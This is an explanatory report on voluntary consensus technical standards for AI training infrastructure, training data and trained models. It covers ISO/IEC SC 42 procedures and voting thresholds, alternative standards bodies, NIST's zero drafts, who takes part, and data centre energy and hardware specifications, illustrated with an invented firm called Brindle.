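# Voluntary consensus technical standards for AI training infrastructure, training data and trained models

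## What is a voluntary consensus technical standard?

A voluntary consensus technical standard is a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics that companies, governments, researchers and other interested parties agree on within a recognised standards body. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Such standards set the size of office paper, the thread of a screw and the signals that run through a network cable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the best known. Since 2017 they have had a joint subcommittee for artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42).

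For AI, such standards concern the infrastructure used to train models, the training data, and the trained models. As an example, an invented firm called Brindle rents a cluster of GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training) from a cloud provider, trains a language model on text it has collected, and publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, for anyone to download. The cluster is in somebody else's building, the text comes from thousands of sources under different licences and includes some personal details, and the weights end up on strangers' computers. Someone deciding whether to use the model would want to know something about all of this, preferably in a form that other developers use too.

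### The definition and the five tests

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), known as Guide 2. A standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is intended for common and repeated use and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". ISO/IEC (2021) repeat this definition in Part 2 of their Directives, the drafting rules for their committees, and they reviewed and confirmed Guide 2 in 2024.

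That leaves open which bodies deserve recognition. US federal policy is more exact. In Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies, OMB (2016), the White House budget office, set five tests for a voluntary consensus standards body:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, under transparent procedures.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
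- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to study drafts and prepare objections, lets participants see each other's objections, and settles conflicts fairly.
- Appeals: somebody impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the body works by general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity".

If a standard includes patented technology, the body must also have a policy under which patent owners license that technology on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty.

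Federal agencies must use standards that pass these tests instead of ones the government writes for itself, except where that would be inconsistent with law or "impractical". OMB defines "impractical" broadly enough to include cases where the consensus standard would be less useful than another, so an agency that wants to avoid a consensus standard usually can. If it uses a government-unique standard instead, it has to report its reasons.

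The tests also matter to competitors who write a standard together, which in another setting might look like collusion. According to Contreras (2019), a 2004 US statute protects standards bodies from "per se" antitrust liability, which applies without any inquiry into effects, while they develop standards. The statute defines such a body by the same five attributes. When a company called NSS sued AMTSO, a group that writes standards for testing anti-malware software, AMTSO claimed this protection. In June 2019 the Department of Justice argued that the court should not dismiss the per se claims, because whether AMTSO qualified was a question of fact, and cited the complaint's allegations about the group's membership.

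### Consensus without unanimity

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the current procedural rules, keeps the Guide 2 definition of consensus. Consensus means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantive issues from any important group with a stake in the outcome. The process must also include an effort to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

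Whether a committee has reached consensus depends on what counts as sustained opposition. An objection counts if it is voiced at minuted meetings, maintained by an important part of a concerned interest, and incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The committee's leaders decide case by case who the concerned interests are and whether an objection qualifies. They record an objection that does not qualify and carry on. They must try in good faith to resolve one that does, but they need not succeed, since the rules expressly deny objectors a veto. Objectors can appeal. Leaders who are in doubt can hold a vote, and formal national ballots follow later under their own rules.

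Whether a draft has reached consensus therefore depends heavily on the chair's judgement. If a single privacy charity objects to a draft on training data at every meeting, the chair might record the objection and proceed anyway, even if the charity is right. The chair probably would not do so if the large cloud providers objected together. Consensus is decent evidence that no important bloc held out to the end, but much weaker evidence that the content is correct.

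### "Shall", "should", "may" and "can"

The ISO and IEC drafting rules give a few ordinary verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that a user has to meet, without deviation, before claiming conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the committee considers particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility or a capability. "Must" is reserved for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature, so it is not a stronger form of "shall". Conventions vary between publishers. For example, OASIS, a consortium that publishes specifications for software and data exchange, uses a capitalised "MUST" for its own requirements.

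If a standard on documentation includes the sentence "The documentation shall state the origin of the data," Brindle can ignore it or follow it for only some datasets. But Brindle cannot truthfully claim that its documentation conforms if it leaves out the origin. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) makes the same point in the foreword to its "zero draft", a preliminary text that NIST, the US standards agency, prepares as a proposal for a standards body. "Shall" carries no regulatory intent there and indicates only what is required to conform.

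Any wider obligation has to come from outside the standard. If a hospital hires Brindle and writes the standard into the contract, the sentence about the origin of the data becomes a contractual duty. Legislation that refers to a standard can have a similar effect.

ISO/IEC also forbid requirements that nobody can verify. They exclude phrases like "sufficiently strong", and any requirement about a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can check it in a reasonably short time. This severely limits what a standard could require of Brindle's weights. A properly drafted standard could not include "the model shall be safe", but it could well include "the developer shall report the results of the following test".

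The letters in a document's number also show what type of document it is. ISO and IEC publish a Technical Specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or support for a full standard is lacking. They publish a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) to meet an urgent market need, based on consensus among a working group's experts or in an outside organisation. Both can contain requirements, but a Technical Report (TR) cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, so a firm's claim to conform to a TR is meaningless.

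### Laws, guidelines, company policies and industry specifications

Unlike laws, ISO and IEC documents do not bind people who never agreed to them, and their drafters may not write legal requirements into them.

NIST's guidelines are voluntary, like these standards, but are produced by a different procedure. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST presentation of March 2026, explains that a standard needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a guideline because NIST takes outside advice on it but decides on the text and publishes it itself. The distinction is less sharp in practice, since some standards refer to the framework.

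A company's own policy is further from being a voluntary consensus standard. If Brindle decides that two engineers must approve every release, no outsider has agreed to the rule and Brindle can drop it at any time. OMB excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct from the term "standard".

Industry specifications are harder to classify. A consortium or an open-source foundation publishes them under its own rules, and engineers may rely on them far more than on anything from ISO. Some consortia would pass all five of OMB's tests, and others would struggle with balance or appeals. Where no consensus standard would serve, OMB tells agencies to consider other standards, so they can still consider a specification from a weaker consortium if it meets their needs, brings good technical and economic results and is widely used in the market. An industry specification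 can also become a formal document, for instance as a PAS.

### What standards fix

Some standards only define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for "AI system" and others, so that different committees use them to mean the same thing. Format and interface standards let products from different makers work together, such as a plug and a socket or two programs exchanging a file. SC 42's project on a data schema for reporting AI incidents, ISO/IEC 25870, is one of these. Measurement standards describe how to measure something so that others can compare the results, as ISO/IEC 4213 does for the performance of classification and recommendation models.

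Product standards specify properties that a product must have, such as the electrical characteristics of a connector in Brindle's rented cluster. Process standards cover how people carry out an activity, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI consists largely of these. Management system standards cover how an organisation as a whole assigns responsibility, assesses risks and responds when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. A firm can run an exemplary management system and still release a poor model, so a certificate does not guarantee that the firm's models are good.

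Drafters also have to choose between prescribing a result and prescribing a method. In ISO/IEC's example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a performance requirement would set the stability and strength that the table has to show under test. Both ISO/IEC and OMB prefer performance requirements where feasible, because they leave engineers free to find a better way. ISO/IEC also normally want tests on the finished product rather than rules about how to manufacture it, though they concede that such testing can be complicated, slow and costly. A performance requirement also depends on having a good test. Engineers have one for the load on a power connector, but tests for the trustworthiness of a language model are much less settled, so AI standards rely more on requirements for process and management.

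### Checking a claim

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements. OMB counts testing, inspection, a supplier's own declaration and certification as forms of it. Brindle could compare its documentation with the standard and declare conformity itself. A customer could send its own engineers to check. Brindle could also pay for certification, in which an independent body examines the evidence and states in writing that the requirements are met.

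An accreditation body checks that a certifier is competent to do this particular work, so Brindle's certificate is more trustworthy if an accredited certifier issued it. Companies sometimes say they are "accredited" to a standard when they mean certified. OMB has no general preference between a supplier's declaration and third-party certification, and lets agencies choose what suits their needs.

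An assessor needs more than a list of requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards, distinguishes requirements for the object being assessed, methods for examining it (such as a test procedure) and the rules of the scheme assessors work under. If a standard has requirements but no agreed method, two honest assessors can reach different verdicts on the same model.

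### Who works on what

No single body covers everything Brindle does. SC 42 works on AI in general, and ISO lists dozens of other committees that exchange documents with it. Outside ISO and IEC, the main bodies here are the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes standards; ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body; and MLCommons, an industry consortium known for AI benchmarks. The table lists only a selection.

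| Object | Brindle's case | ISO and IEC committees | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | The rented GPU cluster | SC 39 (data centres, sustainability); SC 38 (cloud computing); SC 27 (security) | IEEE |
| Training data | The collected text | SC 42 (working group on data); SC 32 (data management); SC 27 (privacy) | MLCommons |
| Trained models | The published weights | SC 42 (trustworthiness, testing); SC 7 (software engineering); SC 27 (security of AI systems) | ETSI, IEEE, MLCommons |
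| Conformity assessment for any of these | Brindle's claims | CASCO, ISO's committee on the subject; a joint working group under SC 42 | |

In the United States, section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which dates from January 2021, covers AI training infrastructure, training data and trained models. In this law, "shall" is binding. NIST "shall" support the development of technical standards and guidelines for promoting trustworthy AI and for testing training data for bias. Its director "may", but need not, support voluntary standards on, among other things, the privacy and security of datasets, advanced chips and hardware designed for AI, and model documentation, including performance metrics and training and testing processes. The director "shall" also develop best practices for datasets, including standards for recording where data came from, why it was created, what uses are authorised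 and which populations it includes or leaves out. Congress authorised $64 million for the whole section in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025.

### How AI standards differ from older ones

Two makers of network equipment need a common interface before their products will work together, so the standard tends to come early. Brindle, by contrast, can train and release a model without any AI standard. NIST describes AI standards as "trailing the technology", and Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the agency, expects them often to come after deployment, particularly in generative AI. A committee that writes a standard after deployment is partly recording what firms already do. The advantage is that somebody has already tried the practice, but the largest firms' habits may become everyone's norm.

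NIST also calls AI standards "sociotechnical", meaning that they deal with people and institutions as well as engineering. For example, an engineer cannot tell from the files alone whether Brindle's text collection treats some group unfairly, because that depends on who uses the model and for what. Lane cites an earlier NIST finding that relatively few SC 42 projects focused on measurement and that none addressed monitoring the effects of deployed systems on society. The finding about measurement may be going out of date, because the SC 42 projects to which NIST was contributing in March 2026 included metrics for language tasks, reliability assessment and two documents on red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.

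Standards committees sometimes start work on a topic before the science is mature. NIST lists terminology, testing methods, security and transparency among the topics ready for standardisation now, and energy use, evaluation datasets and conformity assessment among those that need more scientific work or maturity first. But SC 42 already has a project on conformity assessment schemes for AI, ISO/IEC 42007, and NIST is contributing to it.

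## How is a standard made, and by whom?

Suppose Brindle wants an international standard for recording where training text came from. Under ISO and IEC rules, the proposal must come from a national body, the committee's own secretariat, another committee, the management of ISO or IEC, or one of some outside organisations in formal liaison with the committee. A company cannot propose a standard itself, so Brindle first has to win over the people who decide how its country votes. If Brindle is American, that means joining or lobbying INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42.

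The single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, which sets the procedures described below, took effect on 5 October 2026. It replaces the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee on information technology and the parent of SC 42. Rossi (2026) told ISO's committees in May to expect the change, in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

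### From proposal to publication

SC 42 has participating members (P-members), which are expected to vote and contribute, and observing members (O-members), which follow the work and can comment. The P-members vote on whether to start a project. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of the approving countries must also nominate experts to write the standard. If forty countries approve Brindle's proposal but only three nominate experts, it fails unless two more of the forty nominate experts in a follow-up ballot. A vote against counts only if the country gives a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is valid.

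The experts then write a working draft under a project leader, whom the proposer nominates. They work until they agree, without voting. ISO/IEC require project leaders to set aside their national position, but the clause does not mention their employer's position.

National bodies first comment on the text as a committee draft. Under the rules, most of the technical debate should happen at this stage. The committee must respond to every comment. The chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus, and can keep sending out new drafts until they do. If the experts already agree, the chair can skip this stage.

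The next stage is the enquiry draft, which every national body can vote on, including those outside the committee. If it passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. If it passes but needs changes, it usually becomes a final draft, which national bodies can only accept or reject as it stands. A failed enquiry draft can go to a second vote, return to the committee, become a Technical Specification or be dropped.

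The examples in the last column come from ISO's list of SC 42 projects.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | SC 42 example, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | ISO/IEC 25704, assessing life cycle processes (just approved) |
| Working draft | Experts, by consensus | No fixed period | ISO/IEC 25623, describing machine learning models |
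| Committee draft | The chair, after national comments | 8 to 16 weeks for each round | ISO/IEC 23282, evaluating language systems |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | ISO/IEC 42007, conformity assessment schemes |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging |
| Publication | ISO and IEC staff | 6 weeks | ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment |

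### A ballot that fails with 71% in favour

For an enquiry draft or final draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast by national bodies may be against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes submitted without technical comments.

In a hypothetical ballot on Brindle's draft, the committee has 49 P-members, as SC 42 did in September 2025. Five abstain, 31 vote in favour and 13 vote against. Eight other national bodies also vote, six in favour and two against.

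- P-members in favour: 31 of 44, or 70.5%. The draft passes this test.
- All votes against: 15 of 52, or 28.8%. The draft fails this one.

So the draft fails, although 37 of the 52 countries voting support it. The 15 votes against exceed the limit of one quarter, which is 13 votes. If three of the countries voting against had sent no technical comments, their votes would not have counted. Only 12 of the remaining 49 votes would have been against (24.5%), and the draft would have passed. A country that wants to stop a standard therefore needs someone who can explain in writing what is technically wrong with it.

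The second test, that no more than a quarter of the votes are against the draft, is usually harder to meet. If only P-members vote, a draft that passes this test has at least three-quarters of them in favour, so it also meets the two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule matters only when more than a third of P-members vote no, but enough other countries vote yes to keep the overall share of no votes to a quarter or less.

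Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. ISO has recently extended this principle to projects that several of its committees run jointly. It used to count only the votes of participating members (P-members) of the committee that administered the project, which under-represented the other committees. It now counts the votes of P-members from all the committees involved, with one vote per country.

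### How long it takes

At their usual lengths, the ballots and comment round take 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, 8 for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry draft and 6 for the final draft. A project with a shortened first ballot, no committee stage and no final draft would need only 20. The rest of a project's time goes on drafting, settling comments and waiting for the next step.

A project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, where the final draft goes to a vote, and can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss the deadline. Preliminary work can run for up to 24 months beforehand without counting towards the limit, so an idea can take up to six years to reach its final vote.

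SC 42 has worked slowly compared with the pace of AI development. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee agreed in April 2020 to hold ballots on what became Parts 1, 3 and 4 of its data quality series, ISO/IEC 5259, and approved the project plans that October. Part 4 came out in 2024. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a 36-month timeframe for an amendment that adds generative AI to its terminology standard. Publication was due in October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. As of June 2026, the enquiry vote had closed but the amendment had not been published.

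In the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's working group on computational methods lists a "potential AGI related topic" under work for five or more years ahead.

### Other ways to agree

In the IEEE, individuals or organisations vote instead of countries. A committee normally gives people who have registered an interest in the subject 30 days to join a ballot group. According to IEEE SA's *The Balloting Service & Ballot Group Formation*, a group of individuals needs at least ten voters and a balance of interests, and 75% of the ballots must come back. At least 75% of the returned ballots must be approvals, according to doc.surf's encyclopaedia-style article *IEEE Standards Association*. So 23 approvals can be enough in a group of 40 if only 30 people vote.

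This makes it much easier for Brindle to take part. One of its engineers can pay to join a single ballot without having to persuade a national committee. However, balance depends partly on how voters describe themselves, since IEEE SA asks them to pick the category that best represents their interest. The IEEE is also not clearly faster. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives projects four years, with extensions of a year or more.

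The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate online, does not take formal votes. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list or a meeting. Participants speak as individuals, although most have employers with an interest in the result. The chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the room to hum for or against a proposal. Pete Resnick argued in a 2014 memo on the practice that a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if nobody has answered the technical objection raised by the five. A group can also proceed despite objections from many people if it has considered and answered them.

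In an IETF working group, the chair judges whether there is rough consensus instead of holding a ballot. This protects a lone engineer with a good argument far better than a ballot would, and saves the weeks that ballots take. But the IETF has no quota for consumers, small firms or governments, and people whose employers pay them to spend years arguing on mailing lists have an advantage. A chair who misjudges whether the group agrees can also do a lot of damage before an appeal succeeds.

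CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, also work through national members. CEN/TC 278's *How we work* explains that their final vote is weighted by population, so Germany's vote counts for far more than Malta's. Before that vote, anyone with an interest can comment on the draft through a national body. The members then publish the approved text as a national standard in each country, so a single process covers the whole market. In return, they accept a "standstill", which SBS's *How are standards drafted* describes as a duty to suspend national work on a subject once a European project on it begins. A country that could have moved faster has to wait, even when the European work runs late, as it has for the EU's AI Act. Following a change in EU law, CEN's *Voting policy* also sets separate approval criteria for standards that the European Commission has requested.

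A typical consortium charges companies for membership and gives its founders or highest-paying members more say in its direction. A dozen firms that already agree on what they want can publish a specification in months. Consumers and competitors who had no part in writing it can only accept or reject it, and the standards body that leading AI labs are planning will face the same problem.

A consortium's text can gain formal status later. The *SC 32 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 32, 2025), from the committee on data management, warns that major vendors may move their efforts to other groups and then bring the finished standards back to JTC 1 by a fast track. Rossi describes a new adoption process that replaces the old fast track but serves the same purpose. National bodies still have a say in whether the text becomes an international standard, but it reaches them after most of the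 design choices have been made.

### NIST's zero drafts

Each of these procedures makes it hard to develop a standard quickly with broad participation. People who wanted AI standards repeatedly told NIST that both were needed, and in March 2025 the agency launched a pilot project to address the two needs together. NIST collects suggestions from anyone, writes a preliminary "zero draft" and revises it in public before submitting it for standardization.

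Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, calls this "pre-standardization" work. NIST offered four topics and chose two, the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI. It left aside a map of AI concepts and measures against the risks of synthetic content, though it may return to them. The documentation draft has gone furthest:

- March 2025: NIST launches the project.
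- September 2025: it publishes an outline.
- July 2026: it releases the first public draft, which proposes templates for describing datasets and models.
- 16 September 2026: the comment period closes.

NIST says the next version of the zero draft may be the last, but has not said on its project page which standards body will receive it. The obvious route is through INCITS/AI to SC 42, where the United States could attach the draft to a new work item proposal. ISO and IEC ask proposers to supply a first working draft if they can, so the zero draft fits their procedure well. No revised draft or submission appears to have become public by early December 2026.

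All of this comes before the formal process begins. NIST took 18 months to get from launch to the close of comments, and SC 42's 36-month time limit has not started to run. If SC 42 opened a project in early 2027 and used all its time, the final draft would go to a vote in early 2030, five years after the launch. The scheme saves time overall only if a thorough draft shortens the later stages by more than the time spent preparing it. It might, for example by letting the chair skip the committee stage. But other countries' experts can reopen anything in the text, and NIST expects its drafts to change. SC 42 could also have done similar groundwork as a preliminary work item.

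There is a stronger case that zero drafts bring in more people. Anyone can email comments to NIST for free, or host a session where people who would never write to a standards committee can give their views aloud. Comments become part of the public record. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST may still consider late comments when it contributes to the formal process. But commenting gives people no vote in that process and no guarantee that NIST will defend their suggestions. NIST decides what goes into the draft and openly presents the result as its own proposal.

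### Who takes part in SC 42

In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 49 P-members, 26 O-members and more than 800 experts. Over a third of the national bodies came from developing countries. Around 250 people attend each plenary meeting, half of them online. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports more than 4,500 experts and 500 standards in development across all of JTC 1.

Five working groups do most of the drafting. In November 2024 their convenors came from Canada (foundational standards, including management systems), the United States (data), Ireland (trustworthiness), Japan (use cases and applications) and China (computational methods). The committee's chair and manager were both American, and ANSI, a private body that represents the United States in ISO, runs the secretariat. Six more groups work jointly with other committees on testing, health, functional safety,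 language, conformity assessment and finance.

The workload has grown faster than the reported workforce. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) listed 44 active projects, and the plan a year later listed 61. Both gave the number of experts as "800+". An organisation with one AI specialist cannot follow 61 projects, and even a medium-sized country must choose which ones to follow.

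SC 42's public list of officers gives each officer's national body but not their employer, so it is difficult to say how many of the 800 work for companies. Governments also take part. NIST staff contribute to projects, the European Commission has the highest category of liaison, and some national bodies are part of the state.

China has made international AI standards a priority. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026) reports figures that the country's market regulator gave at a briefing on 24 November 2026. China was leading work on 29 foundational AI standards and 49 for particular industries. It had nearly 400 experts registered across AI work in ISO and IEC, and 155 registrations in SC 42 itself, with someone in every working group. The 155 may count people more than once if they sit in several groups. *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (SESEC, 2025), a report from a European standards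 expert posted to China, put the number of Chinese experts registered in SC 42 at 106 in mid-2025, which would be about one in eight of a total of just over 800.

Those figures can make China's control look greater than it is, because China has one vote and a draft it leads needs the same majorities as any other. Its officials also have reasons to present the numbers favourably. But whoever leads a project usually writes the first draft, and defending a definition already in the text is much easier than getting a new one added. One Chinese-led project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, offers guidance on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the poisoning of models. The regulator called it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. It was at the committee stage in June 2026. According to 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, China also led ISO/IEC 5259-4,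 the part of the data quality series that sets out a process framework.

China's AI standards work combines state direction with corporate participation. The regulator organised leading companies and research institutes to head the 29 projects, and the national AI standards committee had 602 enterprise members and 62 expert members when SESEC reported on it.

### Do large companies dominate?

People often complain that big companies write AI standards to suit themselves, and the available headcounts support at least the claim that big companies write them. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the 143 members of the CEN-CENELEC committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. It found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, and only a small minority for civil society. The campaign group is hardly neutral,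 but nobody has published a comparable count for SC 42 with the opposite result.

Cost explains much of who takes part. SC 42 has recently met in Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi. Taking part online saves the air fare, but an organisation must still pay someone who can read a draft on neural network robustness and send useful comments within eight weeks. A multinational can also place employees on the national committees of a dozen countries where it has offices, while a privacy charity usually works in one country and may have only a half-time employee for this work.

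Outside organisations can take part in SC 42 through liaison. ISO listed 29 of them, and three most clearly represent consumers, workers or civil liberties: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The first two can attend committee meetings, nominate experts and propose standards. The law centre can take part only in working groups and cannot lead a project. None of the 29 has a vote in SC 42. JTC 1 seems to recognise a gap, since it took up the involvement of consumer groups at a meeting in Singapore, with support from the chair of ISO's consumer policy committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

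Unlike small firms and charities, large vendors can also threaten to leave. If a committee on data management resists what they want, they can write their own specification elsewhere and return with a product already on the market.

The usual argument for having companies help write standards is that they know how the systems work. I would not trust a standard on cleaning training data unless someone who had cleaned a large dataset had helped write it, and few people outside industry have worked on the largest ones.

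If only a few countries have the relevant knowledge, ISO and IEC rules let a committee ask permission to start a project with experts from fewer than the usual five countries.

Defenders also point to procedural limits on any one firm's power. A company needs the votes of dozens of countries to win an ISO ballot, and more than a quarter of the votes to block one. The IEEE requires participants to disclose their employer at every meeting and, where relevant, the parent company that controls the employer. Its committees must watch for dominance by any person, organisation or interest and report any they suspect. ISO and IEC committees must answer every comment, including those from liaison organisations. The EU helps fund bodies that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in European standardisation. Two of these, the trade union confederation and Small Business Standards, are in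 liaison with SC 42.

These rules probably stop a single company from dictating a standard's text, but they do much less to stop a whole industry whose members want the same thing, such as fewer disclosures about training data. The rules also require the drafters to answer comments, but not to accept them.

Counting participants does not show who influenced a standard's content. To find that out, a researcher would have to trace clauses back to the comments that changed them, and SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login. The critics have good evidence that participation is unequal, but much weaker evidence that this affects what the standards require.

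### Paying to read the rules

Outsiders often cannot read the finished standards either, because ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their drafts and standards and sell most of the published texts. A student who wants to check what ISO/IEC 42001 requires has to buy it or find a library that has it. Standards bodies answer that sales help pay for the work, and that making the texts free would raise participation fees, which would hurt the smallest participants most.

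The EU's highest court weakened that position for harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four of these standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

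The judgment concerned access to documents and did not abolish copyright in standards. Its reasoning should apply to harmonised standards under the AI Act, but publishers still decide whether ordinary international standards that firms follow by choice are free to access. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, available for free.

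## What do standards for data centres, clouds and AI hardware specify?

Most of the standards that apply to Brindle's rented cluster come from committees other than SC 42, and many are older than large language models. They cover the building, the hardware, the cloud service and security. Security matters most for AI safety, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

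### Buildings and energy

The main international standards for data centre buildings are the ISO/IEC 22237 series, which is based on Europe's EN 50600. The parts cover construction, power, cooling, cabling, physical security and operation. The first part, ISO's *Data centre facilities and infrastructures* (2021), sets out the terms and general principles for the others and classifies data centres by availability, security and energy efficiency.

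Availability has four classes. A Class 1 building has a single power path with no spare components, while a Class 4 building keeps running through a fault even when part of the system is out for maintenance. Physical security also has four classes, from areas open to the public to areas that only named staff with a reason to be there may enter.

Brindle may not need to pay for Class 4. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, so a power cut destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint. The machines are also far more likely than the building to interrupt a run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. ISO/IEC 22237 does not address those interruptions, because its scope excludes the choice of IT equipment and software, as StandICT.eu's *Data centre facilities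 and infrastructures* notes. ISO is still turning Part 7, on management and operation, from a 2018 Technical Specification into a full standard.

For energy, the ISO/IEC 30134 series defines indicators that operators can calculate in the same way, including ones for water, carbon and reused heat. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

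Operators measure both over a year. If the building that houses Brindle's cluster uses 30 GWh, of which 24 GWh reaches the IT equipment, its PUE is 30 ÷ 24 = 1.25. The other 6 GWh goes on cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. If all the energy reached the IT equipment, the PUE would be 1.0. If Brindle's training run uses 2 GWh at the machines, it accounts for about 2.5 GWh of the building's total.

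The PUE depends on where the operator puts the meter. The standard allows three positions, from the output of the backup power system to the input of the equipment. A meter at the backup system counts the losses in the cables beyond it as IT energy, which makes the PUE look better.

PUE also doesn't measure how much training Brindle gets for its energy. If the run processes 5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), that is 2 million tokens per kilowatt-hour. If a bug forces Brindle to throw away a fifth of the work, the useful figure drops to 1.6 million, but the PUE stays at 1.25. PUE can even get worse when efficiency improves, because the fans inside servers count as IT equipment. If the operator replaces them with liquid cooling and cuts IT energy to 22 GWh, with the other 6 GWh unchanged, the building uses 28 GWh instead of 30, but its PUE rises to 1.27.

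PUE is still a reasonable way to compare two cooling systems, and EU law requires operators of all but the smallest data centres to report it. Training has no agreed equivalent, and NIST lists energy use among the topics that need more scientific work before standardisation. In June 2026 two US industry bodies and a national laboratory published an AI Data Center Energy Performance Framework. TMCnet's *New AI Data Center Framework for Design, Development, and Operations* (2026) says it covers the design, installation and maintenance of electrical, heating and cooling equipment, so, like PUE, it mainly concerns the building.

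### Racks and networks

Inside a data centre, industry specifications matter more than formal standards. The Open Compute Project (OCP), which Facebook started in 2011, publishes hardware designs that any manufacturer can build. Its Open Rack specifications set the dimensions of a rack and how power reaches the equipment, so a buyer can order racks from one company and servers from another. Another OCP specification sets the shape and connectors of an accelerator module, the board that carries a GPU or similar chip.

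The power demands of AI hardware strain these designs. A rack of recent GPUs can draw about 120 kW, which requires a current of 2,500 amps at the 48 volts of an Open Rack, but only 150 amps at 800 volts. Heat loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same copper would waste nearly 280 times less energy at the higher voltage. OCP members are therefore working on a high-voltage design. Without a shared design, each supplier of power equipment would have to guess which voltage its customers will choose.

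OCP has also published formats for numbers stored in 8 bits or fewer, which training software increasingly uses to save memory and time. IEEE 754, the general standard for computer arithmetic, does not define formats that small. If two chips round numbers differently, the same training code can behave differently on each.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes two kinds of network in a training cluster. Fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a second network connects the racks. The usual choices are NVLink within racks and InfiniBand between them, and Nvidia is the dominant supplier of both.

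UALink is a rival to NVLink. Its first specification, from April 2025, lets up to 1,024 accelerators read and write each other's memory directly. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft were among its founders. Ultra Ethernet, whose first specification followed in June 2025, adapts ordinary Ethernet for the network between racks. After each training step, the accelerators must combine their results before any can continue, so one delayed message holds up thousands of chips. Older methods usually send all of a message's packets along one path, which can become congested. Ultra Ethernet spreads them over many paths, accepts them in any order and resends only those that go missing.

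Cloud companies that buy AI hardware want these specifications because having a choice of suppliers lets them bargain over price. AMD and the makers of network chips want them because few customers would buy an accelerator that works only with a network nobody else supports. Nvidia has less to gain, and responded to UALink by letting some other chipmakers connect their chips to NVLink. A more open hardware market could make models cheaper to train, but these specifications don't make models safer.

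### Cloud customers and providers

ISO/IEC's cloud vocabulary, now in ISO/IEC 22123, distinguishes cloud service providers from customers and classifies services by what the customer controls. If Brindle rents infrastructure, it chooses the operating system, the software and who may log in, while the provider looks after the building and the machines. If it rents a platform, the provider runs the operating system too. A firm that fine-tunes a model through a web page controls little apart from its data and accounts.

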